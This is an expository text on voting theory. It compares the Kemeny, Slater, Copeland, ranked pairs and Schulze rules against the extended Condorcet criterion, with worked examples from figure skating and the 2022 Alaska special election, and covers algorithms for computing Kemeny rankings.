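The Kemeny rule also rejects some poor rankings that the neighbour condition allows. Suppose three voters submit the rankings abcd, cdab and dabc. The ranking b, c, d, a has 10 pairwise disagreements with the voters. The ranking d, a, b, c has six, fewer than any other, so it is the only Kemeny ranking.

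### Slater's rule

Slater's rule ignores the sizes of the majorities. It returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise defeats, and a tied pair doesn't count as a contradiction in either order. The proof for the Kemeny rule also works for Slater's rule, because swapping two neighbours when the lower one defeats the upper one removes one contradiction and adds none.

Kawashima and Sukegawa state the result in a form that covers both the Kemeny rule and Slater's rule. Each pair of candidates has one weight for each of its two possible orders, with the larger weight on the order the majority prefers and equal weights for a tie. Any ranking with the largest total weight then keeps the blocks in order. The Kemeny rule uses the pairwise counts as weights, and Slater's rule uses 1 if the candidate ranked higher defeats the other and 0 otherwise.

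The two rules can still give very different results, as in this example from Truchon:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | e, a, b, c, d, f |
| 1 | e, a, b, c, f, d |
| 2 | b, f, d, c, e, a |
| 1 | b, d, f, c, e, a |
| 1 | a, c, d, f, e, b |

Without e, the majorities form the linear order a, b, c, d, f. But e defeats a by 6 to 1 and b by 4 to 3, and loses to c, d and f by 4 to 3 each. The Kemeny rule puts e first, which contradicts three majorities, each with a margin of only one vote. Slater's rule puts e last, which contradicts only two majorities, although one of them is 6 to 1. The extended criterion allows both rankings, because the majorities form a cycle through all six alternatives, which puts them in one block.

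I expect most people to side with the Kemeny rule here, since six of the seven voters prefer e to a. Slater's rule makes more sense when only the winner of each comparison is known, as in a tournament where all wins count equally.

### Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule gives an alternative one point for each rival it defeats and half a point for each tie, then ranks the alternatives by points. Subtracting losses from wins gives the same order. In the seven-voter example, a has four points, b and c have three, d and e have two, and f has one.

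The counting argument that proved the Smith criterion for this rule works for any dominant group, not just the smallest. If k of the m alternatives form the group, each member has at least m − k points and each outsider has at most m − k − 1. So alternatives can tie only if they are in the same block.

This count works whatever a tie is worth, from nothing to a full point. The value can affect the order inside a block, however.

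The definition of a defeat matters more. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, awards x the point only if an absolute majority prefers x to y. This makes no difference if every voter ranks every candidate, as he assumes, but it can if some ballots are incomplete. In Alaska's 2022 special election, only Begich's defeat of Palin had an absolute majority behind it. Begich would therefore have one point, and Peltola and Palin would tie at zero, although the extended criterion requires Peltola to rank above Palin.

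### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Ranked pairs goes through the defeats from the largest margin to the smallest. It locks in each defeat unless it would form a cycle with those already locked in, and the final ranking must follow all the locked defeats. In Oakland, it locks in Resnick's 557-vote defeat of Manigo, then Hutchinson's 299-vote defeat of Resnick. It skips Manigo's defeat of Hutchinson, so the result is the same as under the Kemeny rule.

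Each member of a dominant group defeats every outsider, and the procedure never skips any of these defeats. It would skip one only if locked defeats already led from the outsider back to the member, which is impossible because no outsider defeats a member. So every member finishes above every outsider.

Defeats of equal size need an extra rule to decide which comes first, and the choice can change who wins. In the seven-voter example, four defeats are 6 to 1 and all the others are 4 to 3. If a's defeat of b comes first among the narrow ones, e finishes first. If the defeats of e by c, d and f come first, the ranking is b, c, d, f, e, a. But no order of equal defeats can break up a dominant group, because the proof doesn't depend on the order.

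Schulze's method compares chains of defeats. The strength of a chain is the margin of its weakest defeat, and x finishes above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) proves that this relation is transitive, so it never produces a cycle. In Oakland, the chain from Hutchinson to Manigo through Resnick has a strength of 299, compared with 46 for Manigo's direct defeat of Hutchinson.

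If x belongs to a dominant group and y does not, x defeats y directly and no chain of defeats leads from y to x, so x finishes above y. When the strongest chains in both directions are equally strong, the method leaves the pair undecided and needs a tie-breaker, but this can happen only when both candidates are in the same block.

Schulze presents his method as a modification of minimax and cites simulations in which the two agreed almost 99% of the time. They disagree in the nine-voter example, where minimax elects the Condorcet loser, d. Schulze's method puts d last because no chain leads from d to anyone. If all nine voters reverse their ballots, d becomes the Condorcet winner and minimax elects it again. Minimax can therefore pick the same alternative as both the best and, when the ballots are reversed, the worst. Schulze's method avoids this and never elects a Condorcet loser.

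By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total used his method in October 2026. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003, and the Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016.

### Rules that violate the criterion

Any rule that fails to put a Condorcet winner first, or a Condorcet loser last, violates the extended criterion. This settles several cases:

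- **Positional scoring rules**, including plurality and the Borda count, all fail in Condorcet's profile of 81 voters, where none of them puts the Condorcet winner first by itself.
- **Minimax** puts d first in the nine-voter example, although d is the Condorcet loser.
- **Instant-runoff voting** produces a ranking if we list the candidates in the reverse of the order in which they are eliminated. In Alaska this gives Peltola, Palin, Begich. The majorities give Begich, Peltola, Palin, so the Condorcet winner comes last and the Condorcet loser comes second.

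Black's rule is another rule that always puts a Condorcet winner first but still violates the criterion, because it can elect someone outside the Smith set.

The other is Nanson's rule, which always elects a member of the Smith set but has a less reliable order of elimination. If Condorcet's 81 voters reverse their ballots, the majorities form the order c, b, a. Candidate a has 61 points and b has 53, both below the average Borda score of 81, so Nanson's rule eliminates them in the same round and cannot place b above a. Using their scores to break the tie would be worse, because it would place a above b.

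### Two rules for figure skating

In 1998, the International Skating Union replaced a rule that violates the extended criterion with one that satisfies it. Truchon found the old rule in the union's regulations for 1982 and 1994.

The old rule ranked skaters by their median place, the best place at which a majority of judges put the skater there or higher. If two skaters tied on median place, the one with more judges at that place or higher finished ahead. If they were still tied, the rule compared the sum of the places those judges gave, and then the sum of the places from all the judges. The last comparison is equivalent to the Borda count.

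Truchon gives an example with five judges and six skaters:

| Judge | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, e, d, f |
| 2 | b, c, a, d, e, f |
| 3 | b, a, c, e, d, f |
| 4 | d, e, a, b, c, f |
| 5 | d, e, c, a, f, b |

The majorities form the linear order a, b, c, d, e, f, so the extended criterion allows only this ranking. The old rule gives b, a, c, e, d, f. Three of the five judges put b in the top two, so b's median place is second, while a's is third. But three judges prefer a to b. Skaters d and e both have a median place of fourth. Four judges put e fourth or higher and only three put d there, so the rule ranks e ahead of d, even though d defeats e by 3 to 2.

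The old rule could even put a Condorcet loser first. Suppose four of seven judges place e second, each behind a different one of its four rivals, and the other three place e last. Each rival then defeats e 4 to 3, so e is the Condorcet loser. If two of the judges who place e last have a and b in their top two places, and the third has c and d, no rival is in the top two on more than three ballots. So e has the best median place and wins.

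The old rule does respect a different kind of majority, about places rather than pairs. If most judges put one skater exactly second and most put another exactly fourth, the first skater finishes ahead. Truchon reports a 1994 result by Bassett and Persky that ranking by median place is the only method that always respects such majorities and never lowers a skater's result because a judge moved that skater up. In the five-judge example, however, majorities about places conflict with majorities about pairs. Truchon finds the latter more compelling, and I think he is right for a contest between skaters, since its purpose is to decide who performed better than whom.

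The new rule counted how many rivals each skater defeated or tied with, and used the Borda count to separate skaters with the same total. This is Copeland's rule with a tie worth a full point, so it satisfies the extended criterion. Skaters in different blocks never have the same total, so the Borda count cannot change their order, but it can override a majority inside a block. In the seven-voter example, d and e have two wins each, and the new rule puts e directly above d because e has the higher Borda score, although d defeats e.

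Giving a tie the value of a full win is harder to justify. In another of Truchon's examples, with eight judges, one skater defeats one rival, ties with three, and wins under the new rule. If a tie earned half a point, she would be level with two other skaters, and the Borda count would put one of them first. Truchon found no such case in the Olympic data.

### How much the skating results changed

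To see whether the choice of rule mattered, Truchon applied four rules to his 30 Olympic competitions. He compared each two rankings by counting the pairs of skaters that they put in opposite orders. A pair that was level in only one of the rankings counted as half. His results add up to these totals:

| | Kemeny | Borda | Old skating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skating rule | 30 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
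| Old skating rule | 65.5 | 66 | – |
| Borda | 73.5 | – | – |

The new rule was on average one pair away from the Kemeny ranking, less than half the distance of the old rule. The distance was this small partly because of how Truchon handled ties for the smallest total. If there were several Kemeny rankings and their average did not agree with any of them, he used the one closest to the Copeland ranking.

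These differences are small, since a competition with 27 skaters has 351 pairs. But the two skating rules gave the same ranking in only six of the 30 competitions. The final results, which combined the short and free programmes, differed in 11 of 15 events. Most changes affected the middle places.

In the women's short programme of 2002, which used the new rule, the old rule would have reversed six pairs. Skater I would have been 11th instead of ninth, and J eighth instead of tenth. Both are in the large open block, so the extended criterion allows either result. But the old rule would also have put S above R and W above V, which both violate the criterion. The Borda count used by itself would also have violated it, by putting E above D.

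### The three-way Kemeny rule

The Kemeny rule looks only at pairs. Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, propose a version that also looks at larger groups. In the three-way version, a ranking disagrees with a voter once for each pair or trio in which their top choices differ. They use an example from earlier work by Baldiga and Green:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
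|---|---|
| 49 | a, b, c |
| 48 | c, b, a |
| 3 | b, c, a |

Here b is the Condorcet winner, defeating a by 51 to 49 and c by 52 to 48. The ordinary Kemeny ranking is b, c, a. But only three voters rank b first, so any ranking with b on top disagrees with the other 97 about the trio. The three-way rule chooses a, b, c, which has 51 + 51 + 48 disagreements over pairs and 51 over the trio, for a total of 201. The ranking c, b, a has 202 disagreements.

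So the three-way rule does not always put a Condorcet winner first, and in this example it puts a Condorcet loser first, since a loses to both rivals by 51 to 49. Gilbert and colleagues regard passing over the Condorcet winner as a reasonable trade-off for agreeing with 49 voters, rather than three, about the best candidate. But 51 voters rank a last, which makes the choice look much less attractive.

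In *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, Phung and Hamel (2023) give a better argument for counting trios. Many voters care about a few favourites and order the rest almost arbitrarily. The three-way rule gives less weight to preferences near the bottom of a ballot because they decide the top choice in fewer trios.

The rule can override majorities much larger than 51%. Phung and Hamel give an example with 43 voters and nine candidates. Fifteen voters rank a first and b second, 13 rank b first and a second, and the remaining 15 put both at the bottom, with b above a. Candidate b defeats every rival by 28 to 15, or 65% of the vote, but the three-way rule elects a. In the direct comparison b leads a by 13 votes, while a leads b by 14 across the seven trios that contain both, because in each trio a is the top choice of two more voters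 than b.

Phung and Hamel prove that a candidate can lose in this way with any share below two-thirds in every contest, and that three-quarters is always enough to win. A candidate who gets at least two-thirds against every rival must also win. Phung and Hamel say that a two-thirds majority is not enough, but the shares in their examples come close to two-thirds without reaching it.

Suppose that a three-way Kemeny ranking puts y directly above x, and swap them. The swap reduces the disagreements over the pair, and the only trios it affects contain x, y and some z ranked below both. In each of these trios, y is the top choice of at most a third of the voters, because at most a third prefer y to x. At most another third prefer z to x, so x is the top choice of at least a third. The swap never increases the disagreements over a trio, so the total falls. No alternative can therefore be directly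 above x.

Phung and Hamel prove a weaker version of the extended criterion for groups of candidates. The three-way rule ranks one group above another if every member of the first gets at least three-quarters of the vote against every member of the second, and the first group has at most (k + 4)/2 candidates, where k is the number of candidates in the second.

### The rules compared

The table shows which rules satisfy each criterion. Some rules return several rankings. Elkind and colleagues count an alternative as a Kemeny winner if it is first in at least one Kemeny ranking, and the table treats the other ranking rules the same way.

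| Rule | Condorcet winner | Condorcet loser | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skating rule from 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nanson | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | No |
| Borda count | No | Yes | No |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | Yes | No |
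| Plurality | No | No | No |
| Skating rule until 1998 | No | No | No |
| Three-way Kemeny | No | No | No |

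## What the criterion settles about a Kemeny ranking

The Kemeny rule satisfies the extended criterion, so every Kemeny ranking keeps the blocks of a Condorcet partition in order. Truchon proved that we can build a Kemeny ranking of all the alternatives by finding a Kemeny ranking of each block, using only the voters' preferences within it, and joining these rankings in the order of the blocks.

This holds because the total disagreement of a ranking is a sum over pairs, each of which lies either within one block or across two. For a pair across two blocks, the lowest disagreement is the number of voters in the minority, and a ranking reaches this minimum for all such pairs exactly when it keeps the blocks in order. For the pairs within a block, the total can't be lower than that of the block's own Kemeny ranking. The end-to-end ranking reaches all these minimums at once, so no ranking has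 a lower total. Any ranking that misses one of them has a higher total, so every Kemeny ranking has this form.

The number of Kemeny rankings is therefore the product of the numbers of best orders within each block. The theorem holds for every Condorcet partition, not only the finest, and it allows ties in the majority relation. It also implies that if an alternative drops out of one block, the best orders within the other blocks stay the same, a result that Truchon credits to Saari and Merlin (1997).

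### Eight best rankings of 27 skaters

In the women's short programme of 2002, the finest partition left open only the order of six skaters, F to K, and of three others, T, U and V. There are about 10²⁸ ways to rank all 27 skaters. With the blocks, we need to compare only 720 orders of the six and six orders of the three. (Truchon's paper misprints the 720 as 120.)

Only 31 of the 720 orders satisfy the neighbour condition. Truchon scores each of these by its agreements with the judges, so a higher score is better. The maximum would be 135, if all nine judges agreed with the order on all 15 pairs. Four orders tie for the best score, which is only 80:

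| 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | G | H | I | J | K |
| F | G | H | J | K | I |
| F | G | H | K | I | J |
| F | I | G | H | J | K |

All four Kemeny orders of this block put F first, although J defeats F. I is seventh, ninth, tenth or 11th, depending on the order. The other block has two Kemeny orders, UTV and TVU, so the whole competition has 4 × 2 = 8 Kemeny rankings.

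A competition needs one result, so Truchon proposes averaging each skater's places over the tied orders. For the six skaters this gives FGHIJK, one of the four tied orders. For the other three it gives TUV, which Truchon rejects because it contradicts two majorities, while each of the two Kemeny orders contradicts only one. Those two orders are also equally close to the Borda and Copeland rankings, so he had to choose TVU arbitrarily.

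### Why large cases are hard

We can check every order of six skaters, but not of 60. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for every case would also yield one for a huge class of other problems for which none is known. The task is easy with two voters, because each voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking, but it is already NP-hard with four. *Approximate Condorcet Partitioning* (Akbari and Escobedo, 2023) credits this result to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) and to Dwork and colleagues (2001).

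NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many real cases are easier. Akbari and Escobedo report that the largest case solved exactly had 40 alternatives in a 2006 study and 210 in a 2021 study. Splitting the alternatives into blocks can make such cases easier still if the blocks can be found quickly.

### A fast way to find the blocks

Akbari and Escobedo give an algorithm for the finest partition:

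1. Count how many rivals each alternative defeats.
2. Group together the alternatives with equal numbers of wins, and list the groups from most wins to fewest.
3. Starting at the top, check whether every member of the group defeats everything in the later groups. If so, the group is a finished block.
4. If not, merge it with all the groups down to the last one that contains an exception, and check the merged group again.
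5. When a block is finished, move on to the next group.

This works because members of an earlier block always have more wins than members of a later one. Each block must therefore be a run of consecutive groups, and the algorithm merges groups only when necessary.

In the skating example, F has 20 wins, G and H have 19, I and J have 18, and K has 17. F loses to J, so the groups with 20, 19 and 18 wins merge. K defeats I, so K joins them. All six defeat L and everyone after her, so the block is complete.

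Once the pairwise counts are known, the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of alternatives. The number of pairs grows at the same rate, so the algorithm takes roughly as long as reading the counts.

According to Akbari and Escobedo, Yoo and Escobedo (2021) found that splitting reduced the time needed for an exact solution by 25% to 96% in data sets with more than one block and up to 210 alternatives. Betzler and colleagues (2014) reported that splitting made their computations up to 35 times faster.

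Betzler and colleagues also studied a three-quarters majority rule, which applies when an alternative x wins or loses every comparison by at least three to one. The rule places everything that beats x above it and everything else below. They proved that this rule never splits a block of the finest Condorcet partition. Suppose that more than three-quarters of the voters prefer a to x, and more than three-quarters prefer x to b. Then more than half of the voters have both preferences, so a majority prefers a to b, and the Condorcet partition already separates them.

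The reverse is not true. In Borda's profile every majority is 13 to 8, or 62%, so the three-quarters rule settles nothing, but the whole ranking is settled by the Condorcet partition because it puts each alternative in its own block.

### When one block holds almost everything

A single pairwise result can make the partition useless. Suppose 100 alternatives have a clear majority order, except that the last one defeats or ties the first. A chain of defeats and ties then leads from any alternative to any other, so all 100 are in one block.

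This is common in large data sets. Akbari and Escobedo tested 113 data sets with at least 100 alternatives, and in 109 of them the finest partition had either a single block or one with more than 95% of the alternatives. Yoo and Escobedo had found that nearly 40% of their data sets, which had up to 300 alternatives, could not be split at all.

Ties are probably part of the problem. In *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, Phung and Hamel (2026) generated random elections with 50 candidates from the Mallows model. Each swap of neighbouring candidates away from the reference ranking multiplied a ranking's probability by 0.9, so the votes were quite noisy.

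| Voters | Average number of blocks | Average size of the largest block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 47.0 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 49.2 |
| 15 | 5.51 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 3.13 | 40.9 |

Elections with five voters had more blocks than those with ten, and elections with 15 had more than those with 20, even though more voters should make the reference order easier to recover. This is probably because every ballot here was a complete ranking without ties, so two candidates could tie only if the number of voters was even.

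### Settling one pair at a time

Two alternatives in the same block may still appear in the same order in every Kemeny ranking. Phung and Hamel (2025) give a test for this in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, which improves on a test that Milosz and Hamel published in 2020.

Suppose that x defeats y, but a ranking puts y above x with a set Z of alternatives in between. We could move y to just below x, or move x to just above y. Either move subtracts the margin of x over y from the total disagreement. Moving y also adds the margin of y over each z in Z, while moving x adds the margin of each z over x. If either move reduces the total, the original ranking was not a Kemeny ranking.

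We don't know in advance which alternatives would be in Z, so the test allows for the worst case. Write δ for a margin, so that δ(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x). Then x is above y in every Kemeny ranking if, for some weight α between 0 and 1,

δ(x, y) > the sum of max(0, α δ(y, z) + (1 − α) δ(z, x)),

where the sum runs over every z that could still lie between them. If the inequality holds, the weighted average of the two changes is a reduction, so at least one of the moves must reduce the total. The test from 2020 always gave the two moves equal weight, while the newer one uses the best weight for each pair. Each settled pair leaves fewer alternatives that could lie between others, so repeating the test may settle more pairs.

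For example, the extended criterion allows all 24 rankings for the three voters with the rankings abcd, cdab and dabc. The margin of a over b is 3. With α = 1/2, the terms for c and d are both zero, because the two margins in each are 1 and −1. So a must be above b, which leaves 12 of the 24 rankings. The test can't settle any other pair.

Phung and Hamel then use the settled pairs to split the alternatives again. They treat each settled pair as a defeat, even if the two alternatives tie or the majority prefers the opposite order. They also settle some pairs when the two sides of the inequality are equal, which may exclude some Kemeny rankings but never all of them. Finally, they solve small subproblems for pairs that could have only a few alternatives between them.

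The next table gives averages for random elections with 500 candidates and ten voters. A swap factor closer to 1 means noisier votes.

| Swap factor | Largest block, finest Condorcet partition | Largest block after the tests | Pairs the tests settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 27 | 11 | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 58 | 17 | 99.7% |
| 0.85 | 206 | 30 | 99.6% |
| 0.90 | 484 | 100 | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 496 | 95.0% |

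The tests help most at moderate levels of noise. In the last row they settled 95% of the pairs, but the other 5% still linked almost all the candidates together. In elections with 100 candidates, a standard optimisation program ran 200 to 1,000 times faster on average with the tests than with the finest Condorcet partition alone at swap factors of 0.85 and 0.9, but at most six times faster at 0.98.

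Phung and Hamel also applied the method to all the complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The program exceeded the 300-second limit on only four of these data sets.

### Approximate partitions

If a block is still too large, we can split it anyway, but the result may not be a Kemeny ranking. Akbari and Escobedo's approximate method leaves small blocks as they are. For a large block, it starts from the groups whose members have equal numbers of wins and merges consecutive groups only until they reach a size limit, such as 50. It then finds the best order within each piece and places the pieces end to end. If a single group exceeds the limit, the method ties its members, or orders them randomly if ties aren't allowed.

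The order of the pieces may contradict some majorities that a Kemeny ranking would follow. Akbari and Escobedo calculate how much this could add to the total disagreement, which gives a separate guarantee for each data set. Across their 113 data sets, with up to 2,820 alternatives, the weakest guarantee was a total at most 1.3 times the minimum. For the 85 PrefLib data sets with ties, the guarantee averaged 1.02 times the minimum. The method never took more than 90 seconds.

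Approximate partitions were not always the best choice. Five of the data sets each contained four rankings of genes by their possible link to a disease. For these, choosing the input ranking that disagreed least with the others gave a total disagreement that averaged 4.8% above a lower bound, compared with about 11% for the approximate partitions. A method based on linear programming was slower but did better on 22 of the 23 data sets without ties, by up to three percentage points.

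The pairwise tests improve the approximate partitions too. In Phung and Hamel's 2026 experiments with 50 candidates, 20 voters and pieces of at most 16, Akbari and Escobedo's method found a Kemeny ranking in 50 of 100 elections. Adding the settled pairs raised that to all 100. With five voters, it raised the number only from 22 to 26.

A much simpler method is to rank the candidates by their number of wins, as Copeland's rule does. Phung and Hamel show that the total disagreement of this ranking is never more than four times the minimum. This guarantee is weak, but the ranking is quick to compute and satisfies the extended criterion.

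### Leaving out the ties

Under the extended criterion, ties can keep alternatives in the same block. Ando, Sukegawa and Takagi (2022) proposed a stronger version that ignores ties. Kawashima and Sukegawa call it the strong Condorcet criterion.

We draw an arrow from x to y if x defeats y, and no arrow if they tie. Two alternatives are in the same group if we can follow the arrows from each to the other. Under the strong criterion, x must be ranked above y if x defeats y and they are in different groups.

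The two voters with the rankings abcde and adbce show how the extended and strong criteria differ. Their majority graph matches Kawashima and Sukegawa's five-candidate example. Both voters prefer b to c, but d ties with b and with c, so the extended criterion allows any order of these three. Without the ties, the graph has no cycles and every candidate is in a separate group, so the strong criterion also requires b to be above c. This leaves the rankings abcde, abdce and adbce. Each has two disagreements with the voters in total, and all three are Kemeny rankings.

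Every Kemeny ranking satisfies the strong criterion. Suppose one contradicts a defeat between two groups. The arrows between groups can't form a cycle, since the alternatives in it would then all be in one group. So we can reorder the groups so that every arrow between them points down the list, while keeping the original order within each group. Pairs within a group add the same number of disagreements with voters as before, and tied pairs add the same number in either order. The new ranking agrees with every defeat between groups, so its total number of disagreements is lower, which is impossible if the original was a Kemeny ranking.

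The same argument works for Slater's rule, which counts contradicted defeats regardless of their size. It doesn't work for Copeland's rule. Suppose that x defeats y, y defeats three other alternatives, and all the remaining pairs tie. There are no cycles, so the strong criterion requires x to be above y. But Copeland's rule ranks y above x, because y's three wins are worth 3 points, while x's one win and three ties are worth 2½.

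If there are no ties, the two criteria are the same. The strong version should therefore help most in small electorates with an even number of voters, where the finest Condorcet partition often fails to split anything.

### When the final ranking may contain ties

So far, the final ranking has had to put every alternative above or below every other. In some applications it may also declare two alternatives equal. The usual way to extend the Kemeny rule charges 2 points when a voter and the final ranking have a pair in opposite orders, and 1 point when only one of them has the pair tied. If t voters rank x and y as equals, the costs are:

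| Final ranking | Total cost for the pair |
|---|---|
| x above y | 2N(y, x) + t |
| x and y tied | N(x, y) + N(y, x) |
| y above x | 2N(x, y) + t |

Putting x above y carries a smaller penalty than a tie only if N(x, y) is larger than N(y, x) + t, which means that more than half of all the voters must prefer x to y. The extended criterion requires only a simple majority, so it can conflict with this version of the Kemeny rule, as Yoo and Escobedo showed in 2021. Suppose that one voter prefers x to y and two others rank them as equals. Then x defeats y by one vote to none, and the extended criterion requires x to be above y. But that order has a penalty of 2 points and a tie has a penalty of only 1, so the rule produces a tie.

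The difference would have mattered in Alaska's 2022 special election, where Begich had only a simple majority over Peltola. If we treat the candidates that a voter left unranked as equal, the result with the lowest penalty of the 13 possible is a tie between Begich and Peltola, with Palin below them. Its penalty is 501,635 points, compared with 514,499 for the ranking Begich, Peltola, Palin, which follows all three majorities. So this version of the rule elects Begich, the Condorcet winner, only in a tie with Peltola.

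That is a poor result for a single-seat election, particularly since a voter who ranked only Palin may have had a preference between the other two. A tie makes more sense when judges deliberately rank two options as equals.

Yoo and Escobedo repaired the criterion by requiring absolute majorities. If more than half of all voters prefer each member of an earlier block to each member of a later one, every Kemeny ranking keeps the blocks in order, with no ties between them. When no voter ties two alternatives, this is the same as the original criterion.

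Kawashima and Sukegawa went further in 2026. In their graph, an arrow runs from x to y if putting x above y is cheaper than both a tie and the reverse order. Arrows run both ways if a tie is the cheapest result, or is equally cheap as one of the two orders. If all three results cost the same, there is no arrow. They again put two alternatives in the same group if we can follow the arrows from each to the other, and proved two results:

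- If an arrow runs from x to y and they are in different groups, every cheapest ranking puts x strictly above y.
- If a tie is at least as cheap as either order for every pair in a group, some cheapest ranking ties the whole group. Any pair in the group for which a tie is strictly cheapest must be tied in every cheapest ranking.

Consider four voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
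|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | a and b tied, then c and d tied |

Every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d, so by the first result, a and b rank above the other two. The penalty is 2 points for tying a and b and 4 for either order, so they must be tied. For c and d, the penalty is 2 points whether they are tied or c is above d. The rule therefore returns two rankings. Both have a and b tied for first, but c and d are tied in one, and c is above d in the other.

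Neither result settles the order in Alaska. A tie has the lowest penalty for Begich and Peltola, and for Peltola and Palin, so arrows run both ways and all three candidates are in one group. But more than half of the voters preferred Begich to Palin, so a tie does not have the lowest penalty for that pair. If Begich is above Palin, Peltola can't be tied with both of them. We have to compare total penalties to find the ranking with the lowest total.

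## Arguments for and against following pairwise majorities

Supporters of rankings that follow pairwise majorities usually argue either that a majority has a right to get its way or that it is more likely than a minority to be correct. Critics reply that majorities can be a by-product of cycles, and that counting voters ignores how strongly they feel. The extended criterion makes Kemeny rankings easier to find, but that is not a reason to want a ranking to follow pairwise majorities.

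### The majority argument

The simplest argument for electing a Condorcet winner has three premises:

- Between two options, the one that more voters prefer should win.
- More voters prefer the Condorcet winner to any given rival than the other way round.
- Whether x is a better choice than y does not depend on which other options are available.

It follows that the Condorcet winner is a better choice than every rival, so it should win.

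The premise about the Condorcet winner is true by definition. May's theorem supports the premise about two options by showing that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four basic conditions.

The proof is short. A rule that meets these conditions treats voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters. If x and y have equal numbers of votes, swapping them leaves the counts unchanged, so a rule that treats the options alike must declare a tie. If x has more votes than y, suppose that x's extra supporters abstain at first, which produces a tie, and then vote one at a time. The first breaks the tie in favour of x, and the others can't hurt x, so x wins.

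May's theorem doesn't cover choices among three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goodin and List extended it in 2006 to any number of options, for ballots on which each voter names at most one. Plurality rule is then the only rule that meets May's conditions, and it can elect a Condorcet loser. An argument from May's theorem for electing the Condorcet winner therefore also needs the premise about other options.

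### Can other options matter?

The premise that other options are irrelevant when comparing two can't be true in every case if majority rule is right for two options. In a majority cycle, each option would be a worse choice than some other, and there would be nothing left to choose. So a defender has to limit the premise to profiles with a Condorcet winner. The limited premise is consistent but very close to the conclusion that a Condorcet winner should always win. Anyone who doubts that conclusion will also doubt that the other options are irrelevant whenever a Condorcet winner exists.

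The Borda count makes the other options matter, as this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows:

| Number of voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, x | a, b, c, x |
| 2 | b, c, a, x | b, c, x, a |
| 2 | c, a, b, x | c, x, a, b |

Only x has moved, yet the Borda order of the other three reverses, from a, b, c (with 15, 14 and 13 points) to c, b, a (with 13, 12 and 11). Because a, b and c form a majority cycle in both profiles, there is no Condorcet winner that the Borda count fails to elect, so the reversal is less serious than it looks.

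An earlier example is more damaging. When three voters have the ranking a, b, c and two have b, c, a, the Borda count elects b instead of the majority favourite, a. Every voter ranks c below b, so c is hardly a serious candidate, but if c withdraws, a wins by three votes to two. A supporter of the Borda count can answer that the two voters who put c between b and a have told us something about how much they prefer b to a. Whether they have is a question about strength of preference, which May's theorem doesn't settle.

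Another version of the majority argument concerns stability. If y wins although x is the Condorcet winner, more voters prefer x to y than y to x, so a motion to replace y with x would pass. No such motion can succeed against a Condorcet winner. When a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, some motion would succeed against any winner, so its success doesn't always show that the group chose badly. But when there is a Condorcet winner, the group can avoid this instability by electing that candidate, so there should be a good reason for using a rule that elects someone else.

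Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, considers a third version of the argument, which says that majority rule lets as many people as possible get their way. When there are more than two options, he counts pairwise votes instead of people, and the Kemeny ranking agrees with as many of these votes as any ranking can. But the Borda winner receives the most pairwise votes of any single alternative, so the argument works only if we have already decided that the group should look for the best-supported ranking rather than the best-supported alternative.

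### Which majorities to follow

Risse also discusses the mathematician Donald Saari's objection that majorities can give a result few people want. In the example, 800 voters must decide how a school should respond to having more students. Of these, 300 want only to raise teachers' pay, 350 want only to hire more teachers, and 150 want neither. If the school holds separate votes, raises lose by 500 to 300 and hiring loses by 450 to 350, so the school does neither, which only 150 voters wanted.

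Risse replies that these votes do not compare complete plans. He fills in the voters' rankings like this:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 110 | neither, raises, hiring |
| 40 | neither, hiring, raises |
| 140 | hiring, raises, neither |
| 210 | hiring, neither, raises |
| 100 | raises, neither, hiring |
| 200 | raises, hiring, neither |

Raises now defeat hiring by 410 to 390 and defeat doing neither by 440 to 360. Hiring defeats doing neither by 550 to 250. So doing neither, the plan that won the separate votes, is the Condorcet loser.

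Risse says that other ways of completing the rankings lead to the same conclusion, but at least one does not. If everyone who wants raises or hiring ranks "neither" second, then "neither" defeats raises by 500 to 300 and hiring by 450 to 350. It is then the Condorcet winner, although only 150 of the 800 voters rank it first. This result is easier to defend than it first appears, because every voter ranks "neither" first or second. The example is a good reason to vote on complete plans, but it doesn't count against the Condorcet winner criterion.

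### Votes as evidence

Condorcet's own argument for following majorities assumes that the alternatives have a correct order, which the voters are trying to find. As Truchon explains, Condorcet assumed that each voter judges each pair correctly with a probability p greater than one half, and that these judgements are independent across pairs and voters. For two alternatives, this leads to Condorcet's jury theorem: as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

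For more alternatives, we can ask which ranking makes the observed votes most likely. If a ranking is correct, each pairwise vote that agrees with it had probability p, and each one that disagrees had probability 1 − p. With A agreements and D disagreements, the probability of the votes is proportional to

p^A (1 − p)^D.

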